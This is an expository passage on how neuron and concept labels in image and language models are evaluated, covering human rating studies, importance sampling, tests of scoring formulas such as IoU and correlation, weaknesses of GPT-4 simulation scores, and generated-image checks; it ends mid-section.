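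Oikarinen and Weng describe the result as a good match for 65.5 percent of the units, but this figure is an average score that counts a "yes" as 1 and a "maybe" as 0.5, so the share of "yes" answers must be lower. The two evaluators disagreed about 31.6 percent of the units. For 2.4 percent of the units, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and for the other 29.2 percent, one of them answered "maybe". At least 14.6 percent of all answers were therefore "maybe", and between 32 and 58 percent were "yes".

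Labels in the first layer scored highest, at about 0.81 in both networks, and those in a middle layer of the place-recognition network scored lowest, at 0.41. A low score doesn't always mean the method failed, because some of these units probably have no simple description.

Oikarinen and Weng later repeated the exercise with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers rated their agreement with each label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for up to 200 units per layer. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57. The workers also rated some units labelled with random words from the vocabulary, and these averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect's average is therefore about 40 percent of the way from the random-word average to the maximum of 5.

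### Ratings of Label-free CBM

Oikarinen and colleagues used the same format for Label-free CBM. Workers rated all 4,505 concept units of the ImageNet model against their intended concepts, and the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer of the backbone, ResNet-50, against labels from CLIP-Dissect. The concept units averaged 3.91 and the backbone units 3.65. Four of the researchers then rated 100 units from each model without knowing which model each unit came from. Their averages were lower, at 3.66 for the concept units and 3.30 for the backbone units, but the gap was slightly larger.

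With thousands of units, the difference is certainly not due to chance, but the comparison favours the concept units because Label-free CBM had discarded those that matched their concepts poorly. The backbone units were not filtered in this way, so they include any without a nameable meaning. The difference is also small compared with the effect of the set-up. In the earlier CLIP-Dissect study, which used different probing images to label the units, a sample from the same backbone layer averaged 3.50 rather than 3.65.

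In a second task, workers judged explanations of individual decisions. They saw an image and two lists, each giving the five concepts with the largest positive contributions to one model's prediction, and chose the more reasonable list. All the models had classified the image correctly. About 65 percent of the answers favoured Label-free CBM over an ordinary ResNet-50 whose units had CLIP-Dissect labels. When Oikarinen and colleagues excluded workers who had contradicted themselves at least once, this share rose to between 74 and 79 percent, depending on whether the ResNet-50 had a sparse final layer.

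They also compared Label-free CBM with a version that lacks the sparse final layer, and the workers had hardly any preference. This surprised the researchers, because the top five concepts often account for 60 to 70 percent of a decision in the sparse version but only a few percent in the dense one. The workers couldn't tell this because they saw only the concepts' names. Asking people whether an explanation is reasonable mostly tests whether the words suit the picture, so people may approve a list that explains almost nothing about the decision.

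### Factuality and groundability in LaBo

Yang and colleagues asked people about individual images instead of whole sets. They took the five most heavily weighted concepts for each of up to 20 classes per dataset, and three annotators judged each concept. An annotator saw a phrase and 12 images, and selected those with a part or aspect that the phrase describes. Two of the 12 were controls, drawn at random from other classes. The other ten depended on the measure:

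- **Factuality** is the share of ten images of the concept's own class that annotators select. It measures whether GPT-3's phrase is true of the class.
- **Groundability** is the share of the ten images with CLIP's highest scores for the concept that annotators select. It measures whether CLIP and people mean the same thing by the phrase.

The table gives averages over 11 datasets for LaBo and for two simplified versions.

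| Version | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| with concepts picked at random from the candidates | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| with random initial weights | 14.1% | 20.2% |

These numbers are low. A typical important concept applied to only two or three of ten pictures of its class. People usually found a phrase true of only one or two of the ten images that CLIP scored highest for it. This low groundability is more worrying, because CLIP's concept scores are the only information the classifier has about an image.

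LaBo's concepts scored much higher on ImageNet than on the other ten datasets. Those ten average 21 percent for factuality and 12 percent for groundability, so the overall averages imply ImageNet scores of roughly 51 and 35 percent. On ImageNet, LaBo's concepts also scored higher on both measures than concepts taken from Wikipedia sentences and dictionary definitions. Yang and colleagues report that both simplifications made the ImageNet results worse.

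Over all the datasets, though, LaBo's selection of concepts barely improved factuality and cut groundability by more than a third. Yang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, because the selection favours varied concepts that separate the classes, and these tend to be specific and harder for CLIP to recognise. For example, "brown fur" is easy to find in a picture but fits many animals, while a phrase that singles out one species may combine several details that CLIP can't recognise in combination.

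The effect was largest for CIFAR-10, where groundability fell from 23.1 percent with random concepts to 5.7 percent with selected ones. The images are tiny, and annotators had trouble making things out, calling "blue nose and tail" non-visual, for example. But they had the same trouble with both sets of concepts, so poor resolution alone can't explain the drop. One of the three most heavily weighted concepts for "horse" was "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which presumably came from GPT-3's description of a truck. The classifier still classifies 97.8 percent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly.

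The scoring method may have made the results look somewhat worse than they are. Yang and colleagues discarded an annotator's answer if it included a control image, unless all three annotators had done the same. This rule filters out careless clicking, but for general concepts such as "brown" or "round", a control image may really show the concept. The rule can then discard the answers of careful annotators and keep those of annotators who selected too few images. Annotators also agreed only about 70 percent of the time.

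Yang and colleagues conclude that their concepts are largely understandable, visual and factual. The first two claims are reasonable, since annotators marked only 5 percent of the concepts as non-visual, 8 percent as nonsensical and 10 percent as containing unknown words. The third is hard to reconcile with an average of 24 percent for factuality.

### Rating labels over all the images

The studies of units so far tested only the top images, and so measured only recall, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead used human answers to estimate the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of its concept over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Workers saw a label and 15 images and selected every image that contained the concept.

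Asking three people about every image would cost about $600 for a single label. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a ground beetle, a random sample of 100 will usually contain none.

The solution is importance sampling, which shows people the most informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. Let $\bar a_i$ be the unit's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the presence of the concept, both shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ over all $N$ images, so the images that matter most are those where this product is far from zero. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ in advance, but SigLIP, an image–text model similar to CLIP, can supply a rough guess $\bar c_i'$. The method draws image $i$ with probability

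$$q_i \propto \left| \bar a_i \, \bar c_i' + 0.001 \right|$$

where the small constant is there to give every image some chance. From the set $S$ of images drawn, it estimates the correlation as

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{1/N}{q_i} \, \bar a_i \, \bar c_i$$

If an image is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under random sampling, it counts for a tenth as much. A bad prediction from SigLIP therefore makes the estimate less precise but shouldn't bias it. In tests with known answers, this method needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

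Human error is the other problem. On five units with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If one worker with that error rate searched all 50,000 images for the 50 beetles, they would find about 43 of them and wrongly select about 6,500 other images.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore combine the answers with Bayes' rule. If each worker errs independently 13 percent of the time, the odds that the concept is present become

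$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left( \frac{0.87}{0.13} \right)^{\text{yes} - \text{no}}$$

where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of workers who did and didn't select the image. The researchers tried two starting points. One gives every image a 1 percent chance of containing the concept. Two "yes" answers then raise the probability to 31 percent, and a split vote leaves it at 1 percent. The other starts from SigLIP's own estimate for the image, which cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720.

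Using SigLIP's estimate brings a saving but makes the result partly a machine's judgement. SigLIP's probability can be as low as 0.1 percent, and two "yes" answers then raise it to only about 4 percent. When SigLIP's estimate is confident, it outweighs both people's answers.

The main study covered 100 units in each of two ImageNet networks, with 90 images per label and two workers per image. It compared five methods, including INVERT, which picks the label that best separates a unit's high activations from its low ones, and MAIA, a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a unit. The table shows the average correlations, first with the 1 percent starting point and then with SigLIP's.

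| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.12 / 0.19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.12 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but this version used SigLIP to choose its labels, so the second number in each cell may overstate its performance. Its lead is only 0.02 to 0.03 in the first numbers, which depend less on SigLIP, and each method's standard error is 0.01 to 0.02. The evidence that it beats CLIP-Dissect is therefore fairly weak, though a method designed to fit all activations would plausibly do well on a test that uses them all.

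The two methods that use language models to write labels did no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues suspect that these labels are too specific, because they describe only the top images, and that their quality varies more from unit to unit. They are also much slower to produce. MAIA would need about 255 hours to label the ResNet-50 layer, which CLIP-Dissect labels in five minutes.

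All five methods did badly in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the unit's activation. Human error lowers the correlations, but it can't be the main reason they are low, because SigLIP's scores without any human ratings gave at most 0.30. People can thus agree that a label suits a unit's top ten images even when it predicts very little of the unit's activation on the other 49,990. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, concludes that the field needs better methods or more interpretable networks.

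### Strongly connected units

Labels this imprecise can still be useful. Oikarinen and Weng used theirs to study the connections between units in a network. They found a weak correlation between ResNet-50's final-layer weights and the similarity of the connected units' labels. They concluded from this that more strongly connected units encode more similar concepts, and that single units in the second-to-last layer already represent some classes quite completely.

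The general trend can hold even if some labels are wrong. Random errors would weaken the correlation, so the real connection could be stronger than measured. But one kind of systematic error could create the correlation. For example, a unit for smooth blue-grey shapes may have a large weight to the heron neuron and also get the label "heron". The weight and the label would then match even though the unit represents only part of what makes a heron. The claim that single units represent whole classes therefore depends on the labels being right, which the correlation can't establish.

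### Correcting a classifier by hand

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can use the concept names to fix mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues examined their ImageNet model's errors and found four causes: a wrong or ambiguous label in the dataset, a missing concept, a wrong concept score, and a wrong weight in the final layer.

A wrong score can be corrected for a single image. The model misclassified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, because its unit for "a hat" was strongly active. Setting that activation to zero gave the right answer. Correcting a wrong weight might also help with other images, because a weight affects many of them. In one case, the model misclassified a hamper as a shopping basket. The concept "made of rope or string" was among the most active, and after some research the team decided that hampers are more often woven. They raised the weight from this concept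 to "hamper" by $\Delta w$ and lowered its weight to "shopping basket" by the same amount.

The size of the change follows from the arithmetic of the final layer. Let $f$ be the concept's activation on the photograph and $\Delta a$ the lead of the wrong class. The edit shifts the balance between the two classes by $2 f \Delta w$, so to make the right class win by a margin $b$, one needs

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + b}{2f}$$

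If the wrong class leads by 1, the activation is 2.5 and the desired margin is 0.5, then $\Delta w$ is 0.3.

Five such edits changed 10 of the model's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98 to 72.02 percent. Accuracy on the ten classes involved rose by 4.2 percentage points. This probably overstates the gain slightly, because the researchers used validation images both to pick edits that helped and to measure the gain.

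The formula doesn't depend on the concept's name, so it would correct the hamper photograph even if the name were nonsense. The name matters for choosing a unit whose new weight will also be right for other hampers. If the unit named "made of rope or string" really responded to brown objects on a floor, for example, the reasoning about woven hampers would be wrong, though the edit might still help. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking edits on further images, which protects against bad edits. One could find out how much the names contribute by making the same edits with active concepts chosen without looking at their names.

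### Looking for concepts that nobody named

In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to test whether the image network of a model called CVCL had learned to recognise things that were never named in its training data, such as rugs. CVCL is a small relative of CLIP that Vong and colleagues had trained on about 200 hours of video from the viewpoint of one child, aged 6 to 25 months, together with transcripts of what adults said to the child. It can match a picture to a word only if the word occurs in the transcripts.

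They labelled its units with a vocabulary of 30,427 words. The probing images included a collection of objects on white backgrounds, in 200 classes. Because they knew that some labels would be spurious, they then tested them:

1. For a class such as "rug", find the units with that label and keep the one that matches it best.
2. Show the network four pictures, one of a rug and three of other objects.
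3. Choose the picture that activates the unit most.

Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. For classes missing from the transcripts, the units were right 76.8 percent of the time. For classes that occur there, they were right 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent when CVCL matched pictures to words in its usual way. A network trained on the same video without speech scored 78.0 percent on the classes missing from the transcripts, which supports the idea that the pictures alone were enough.

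The test shows that some units can pick out objects the adults never named, even if "rug" is a poor description of what the rug unit detects. It does not establish whether the network has a concept of rugs, because on a white background, a unit that responds to flat patterned rectangles would usually choose the rug over three random objects. The units also had an advantage because the test included only classes for which CLIP-Dissect had found a unit, and the labelling had used pictures from the same collection.

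CLIP-Dissect found units in CVCL for slightly under half of the 200 classes, but it also found units for about 28 percent of the classes in a copy of the network with random weights. Many class names can therefore be assigned as labels without any learning, so the number of labels found is poor evidence of what the network learned from the child's experience.

Ke and colleagues also compared the ages at which people say they learned the words for the concepts. The average was 5.0 years for words in the transcripts and 6.8 for the others. They take this as a sign that the network acquires a basic visual understanding of some things before it is trained on their names. But adults talking to a toddler mostly use words that children learn early, so the same difference would probably appear even if many of the labels were wrong.

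## Scores for labels and tests of the scores

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most papers also score their labels automatically, and almost every research group has its own score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng asked which of these scores deserve trust. They went through the evaluations in 19 studies and found that all of them compare two lists of numbers:

- the activation vector $a_k$, which holds the activation of unit $k$ for each input
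- the concept vector $c_t$, which holds a number for each input saying how clearly concept $t$ is present

In this framework, called NeuronEval, evaluations differ in four ways: the formula that compares the neuron's activations with the concept vector, the source of that vector (people, an annotated dataset, a model, or the prompts behind generated images), whether each number describes a whole input or only a pixel or token, and which inputs are used. Network Dissection, for example, takes its concept vector from outlines drawn by people, works pixel by pixel and uses IoU.

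A few evaluations don't fit this framework. One compares a label's wording with that of a correct label, which assumes that the unit has one. The framework also covers only what activates a unit, not what the unit does to the network's output.

### Formulas for comparing the two lists

Many of the formulas need yes-or-no answers. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that strongly activate the unit, such as the top 0.5 percent, and $C$ the set of inputs that show the concept. Then

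$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Recall is the share of strongly activating inputs that show the concept. Precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that strongly activate the unit. (Some papers swap the two names, because one can also treat the unit as a detector and ask how well it finds the concept.)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

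$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap C|}{|A| + |C|}$$

It is closely related to IoU. Since $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1 + \mathrm{IoU})$, the two always rank labels in the same order.

Correlation doesn't need a cut-off. As in the study of human ratings, both lists are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then their matching values are multiplied and the products averaged. Cosine similarity is calculated the same way, but without subtracting the means.

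The area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC, uses a cut-off for the activations but not for the concept scores. Step $n$ counts the $n$ inputs with the highest concept scores as showing the concept, which gives a precision $P_n$ and a recall $R_n$. The AUPRC is the sum of $(R_n - R_{n-1})P_n$ over all steps. Suppose a unit is active on two images, which rank first and third by concept score. After the first image, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. Recall stays at 0.5 after the second image, so that step adds nothing to the sum. After the third, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. The AUPRC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2/3 \approx 0.83$.

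### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the difference between the formulas with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates on the first three, so its correct label is "pet". Four candidate labels get these scores:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
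| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores because every image of a dog or cat activates the unit. Only IoU scores "pet" above the other labels.

### Missing labels and extra labels

The example suggests two tests that any formula should pass. Each test damages a unit's correct concept vector and checks whether the score falls.

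The missing-labels test deletes each positive entry with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats, or a label that names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts. The extra-labels test marks other inputs, chosen at random, as showing the concept until about twice as many inputs are marked. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "bird" for a unit that responds only to birds in flight.

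Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran both tests on simulated units that match a concept perfectly and on real units in eight settings. The real units included output neurons, hidden units, the concept units of a bottleneck model and the output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. A formula detects the damage to a unit's concept vector if the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, it must detect the damage more than 90 percent of the time in both tests, for both real and simulated units.

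The table shows the results for real units. AUROC is the probability that an input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than an input without it. Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the inputs in the two lists.

| Formula | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels |
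|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Of the 18 formulas tested, only the last five in the table pass. Recall can never pass the extra-labels test, because marking more inputs as showing the concept can't lower the share of active inputs that show it. WPMI gave mixed results, depending on its settings. CLIP-Dissect uses a version of WPMI to choose labels.

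Some results differ from the averages. For the output neurons of a place-recognition network, F1 and IoU detected missing labels only 57 percent of the time and AUPRC 84 percent, while correlation and cosine similarity did so 99 percent of the time. For the hidden units, the "correct" concept was the class or group of classes with the highest IoU, which gives IoU an advantage. Correlation still detected missing labels every time without that advantage.

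Real concepts don't grow and shrink at random, so they also ran the tests with real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They replaced the concept of an ImageNet class with the smallest category that contains it, as one might replace a breed with "dog". The same formulas passed, but some of the others detected the change more often than they had with random additions. The detection rate for a reversed form of AUROC, for instance, rose from 17 to 52 percent. Random additions are thus a somewhat harsher test than real categories.

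### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Most of the failures occur because many formulas give credit for every input where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Accuracy is weak for the same reason in the work on guarantees.

A perfect unit for one ImageNet class is active on 0.1 percent of the images. If half of the concept's labels are missing, the unit and the labels disagree on 0.05 percent of the images, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995. If there are twice as many labels as there should be, accuracy falls to 0.999. AUROC also barely changes when labels are missing. The images that lost their labels now count as lacking the concept, but they are only one in 2,000 of that group, so the unit is still more active on a labelled image than on almost all the images in the group.

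F1 and IoU ignore inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. In both tests, F1 falls to 2/3 and IoU to 1/2, no matter how rare the concept is. Correlation includes those inputs, but it divides by the standard deviations, which are small when positives are rare. For rare yes-or-no concepts, correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. In each test, either precision or recall is 1 and the other is 0.5, so correlation falls to about 0.71.

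If a concept were present in half of all images, even accuracy would drop by a quarter or more. Researchers who test a score only on common concepts may therefore miss the problem. The problem matters most for sparse features, because they are trained to be active as rarely as possible.

### Which formulas find the right label

Detecting a damaged concept vector is only a minimum requirement for a score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also checked whether each formula gives correct labels higher scores than wrong ones, again using units whose meaning is known. They scored every pair of a unit and a candidate concept. For example, 1,000 output neurons and 1,000 class names give a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. Their measure of how well the score separates correct pairs from wrong ones is itself an AUPRC, which equals 1 when every correct pair scores higher than every wrong one.

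Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, F1 at 0.81 and precision at 0.80. Recall scored 0.67 and Spearman correlation only 0.09. Spearman does badly because it gives every step in the ranking equal weight, so the tens of thousands of images that hardly activate the unit outweigh the few that do.

The test results depend heavily on the candidate labels. Recall scored 0.999 when the candidates were just the ImageNet class names, but 0.08 when the researchers added broader categories and units for them. Correlation still scored 0.94. None of the ImageNet classes includes another, so tests that use only their names, like most tests on output neurons, don't check whether a formula can distinguish "dog" from "animal". A vocabulary of 20,000 common words contains both, so these tests make a recall-like score look much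 more reliable than it is.

Cosine similarity has a flaw that the averages don't show. In a bird classifier, adding 1 to every activation of the concept units makes no important difference, since the next layer can subtract it. Yet this lowered the result for cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for all the other formulas stayed the same. Under cosine similarity, a unit with a high average activation resembles any concept that is nearly always present. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the mean, so it is the better choice of the two.

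The ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests because most of the units used for it are output neurons, which may differ from hidden ones. Correlation's results also varied widely, from nearly 1 on ImageNet classes to 0.47 on directions trained to detect bird attributes in CLIP's activations, though it was still the best formula on those directions.

A research group that lacks the resources to fill in the whole concept vector can estimate recall by having people rate the top images, and precision by testing the neuron on new inputs made to show the concept. It can then combine the two estimates into F1, so that each compensates for the other's weakness.

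### Having a language model predict the activations

The most common automatic score for labels in language models comes from simulation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to grade the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

1. GPT-4 reads a neuron's label and a passage of text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
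2. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over all the tokens in ten passages.

In NeuronEval's terms, GPT-4's predictions are the concept vector and the formula is correlation, which passes both tests. The problem is the choice of passages. A typical neuron is inactive on most text, so ten random passages would reveal little about it. Bills and colleagues therefore used five passages that activate the neuron most and five random ones.

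When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng sampled 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, correlation failed the extra-labels test. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to a concept present in 0.1 percent of inputs, but its label applies to those inputs and an equal number of others. Over all inputs, the correlation is about 0.71. In the sample, all of the top inputs fit the label, so the label gets a perfect score unless one of the 25 random inputs fits it without activating the unit. The chance of that is $1 - 0.999^{25}$, or about 2.5 percent. In their simulation, the extra labels lowered the score 2.7 percent of the time.

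The research group EleutherAI describes a language-model feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it fits all the top passages, and five random passages will rarely contain "stop" in any other context.

Sampling the top inputs more heavily is fine if the score corrects for it, as the importance sampling in the study of human ratings does. The simulation score has no such correction. On neurons with known meaning, sampling top and random inputs reduced correlation's result from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below recall's.

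### A stricter test of the same labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate labels with high simulation scores are. They drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that, by their count, scored at least 0.8.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid and removed the rest. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fits the label.

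The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. The neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and the neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years activated on "1959" but not on "2003". The labels still contain information, because labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a top score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The neuron doesn't activate on half of what the label covers, so the label's precision is 0.5. The simulation score will reflect this error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5 percent.

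Among the 300 labels, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. This is limited evidence against the simulation score, because all of the labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a score that separates good labels from bad ones over its whole range may not do so within such a narrow band. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 had written the labels to describe strong activations, so some of the missing recall may come from weak responses that the labels weren't meant to cover. That can't explain the low precision, which comes from neurons that don't respond at all to things their labels cover, such as "Thursday" for a neuron labelled "days of the week".

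They also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons represents the year, setting those neurons to the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried such swaps for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels and scores changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they changed it somewhat more often.

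The swaps worked far better when Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons whose activations matched the concept in the test sentences. In the first layer, the best 20 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect. But this was still hundreds of neurons, and they found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as it should. These results count against using the labels to choose which neurons to edit, and against the idea that one neuron carries a concept by itself.

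### High scores without reading the label

A score for a label should depend on the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well predictions could score without using the label, on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the actual activations. The released files list each neuron's five top passages first, and a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those passages and 0 for every other token scored 0.227.

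GPT-4 didn't know the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule, but the rule shows how much of the score depends on telling top passages from random ones. Predicting each passage's true average activation, with no information about individual tokens, would score 0.288. A label that gives only the topic of the top passages could therefore beat GPT-4's average without identifying which words activate the neuron. Chen recommends separately reporting how well the predictions match the activations within passages.

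A second score, called fuzzing, has a similar weakness. A program marks some tokens in a passage, and a language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In passages that activate the unit, the program marks the most active tokens. In the others, it marks a larger number of tokens, chosen at random. For sparse features of the small version of GPT-2, it marked 1.9 tokens on average in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule that counts the marks and compares the count with the number an inactive passage gets, without using the label, was right 96.9 percent of the time (averaged over the two kinds of passage), compared with 83.8 percent for the language models, which were given the labels.

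The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the only scorer still available in its original form did as well as before. Labels also matter in the simulations, where a newer scoring model gave an average correlation on the 400 neurons of 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Chen concludes that the level of such a score reveals little about a label, but finds no evidence that published rankings are wrong.

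*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in scores comes from how researchers set up the scoring. Labels from different papers can therefore score differently for reasons unrelated to the labels, so rankings depend on comparable scoring conditions.

Even under identical conditions, a low score may mean that the unit has no simple description rather than that the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make this objection to using labels to compare sparse autoencoders. Conversely, Chen cites two studies in which sparse features of language models with random weights, or features with random directions, scored nearly as well as those of trained models.

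### When the concept vector is wrong

Both tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng start from a correct concept vector. In practice, the vector often comes from a model, and a sound scoring formula can't correct the model's errors. Correlation scored 0.94 on ImageNet classes and broader categories when human class labels were used as the concept vector, but 0.70 when SigLIP's estimates replaced them.

The best formula also changed. AUPRC came first, ahead of correlation, in all three settings where SigLIP supplied the concept vector. A likely reason is that AUPRC uses only the order of the concept scores. It doesn't matter if SigLIP gives one photograph of a lizard 0.9 and another 0.3, as long as both rank above everything that isn't a lizard.

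For text, the concept vector also depends on how the grader interprets the label. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Each reading gives a different concept vector and a different score. They suggest that a formal language might work better than English for labels, though it would be harder to read.

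Feldhus and Kopf raise a related concern about simulation. A high score may mean that the label is good, or that the simulator is good at guessing which words in a passage a neuron might respond to. Shuffling the labels, as Chen did, helps distinguish these explanations.

### Grading CLIP with CLIP

The errors are hardest to detect when the same model chooses the label and supplies the concept vector for grading it. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose labels, so if CLIP also grades them, the grade mostly reflects the same information that led to the choice.

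Suppose a unit responds to stripes and is active on 50 of 1,000 photographs: 10 of zebras and 40 of striped shirts and awnings. CLIP associates stripes with zebras so strongly that it scores the word "zebra" as present in all 10 zebra photographs and in 30 of the other 40. CLIP-Dissect labels the unit "zebra". With CLIP's concept vector, the label has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. With a person's concept vector, precision is still 1, but recall is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. F1 passes both tests, but the score still depends on whose concept vector is used.

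Published evaluations vary in how much they judge labels with the same score or model that produced them. Oikarinen and Weng used a version of WPMI, computed from CLIP's scores, both to choose CLIP-Dissect's labels and as one measure of their quality. Their estimate of how many units have usable labels depends largely on such a score. In OpenAI's work, GPT-4 both wrote the labels and simulated the neurons, so OpenAI's summary of the paper says that labels scoring at least 0.8 explain most of a neuron's top activations "according to GPT-4".

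Researchers can also adjust the unit itself to raise its score. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues started with random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-4 describe each direction, adjusted the direction to raise its simulation score, and repeated these steps. The average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's own neurons. The resulting directions may really be easier to describe, but the procedure favours any direction whose activations the simulator predicts well on top-activating and random passages, even if its label is too broad.

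Using a different model as grader helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. SigLIP is a separate model from CLIP, but it also learned from images and their captions, and may have picked up the same associations between stripes and zebras. In the study of human ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP's scores and people's answers put the labelling methods in a similar order. This supports using SigLIP to compare methods, but gives much less support to the score of any single label, since errors on individual units can cancel out in an average.

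As a separate safeguard, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng recommend grading labels on inputs that were not used to choose them. The best of 20,000 words on one set of images will owe some of its lead to chance. New images remove this advantage but not the shared error, because CLIP will still misidentify striped shirts as zebras.

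## Generated images and interventions on neurons

Two labels can tie even when people fill in the concept vectors carefully. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for the class "ski". Suppose that all 50 show skis on a snowy slope and that no other photograph shows skis or a snowy slope. The concept vectors for "skis" and "snowy slope" are identical, so every formula gives the two labels the same score. If two of the 50 photographs showed skis in a shop window instead, the choice between the labels would depend on those two.

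Scores on existing images show only which concepts accompany high activations. To tell whether a unit responds to skis or snow, researchers have to change one and keep the other, for example by showing the network skis on sand or snow without skis. They can also change the unit's activation directly, but this tests how the unit affects the network's output, not what activates it.

### Making pictures of a label

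Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turn a label into new images and check whether the unit responds to them.

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes 50 pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of polka dots".
2. The network processes these pictures and a set of control photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset it was trained on.
3. Two scores compare the activations $A_1$ on the generated pictures with the activations $A_0$ on the control photographs.

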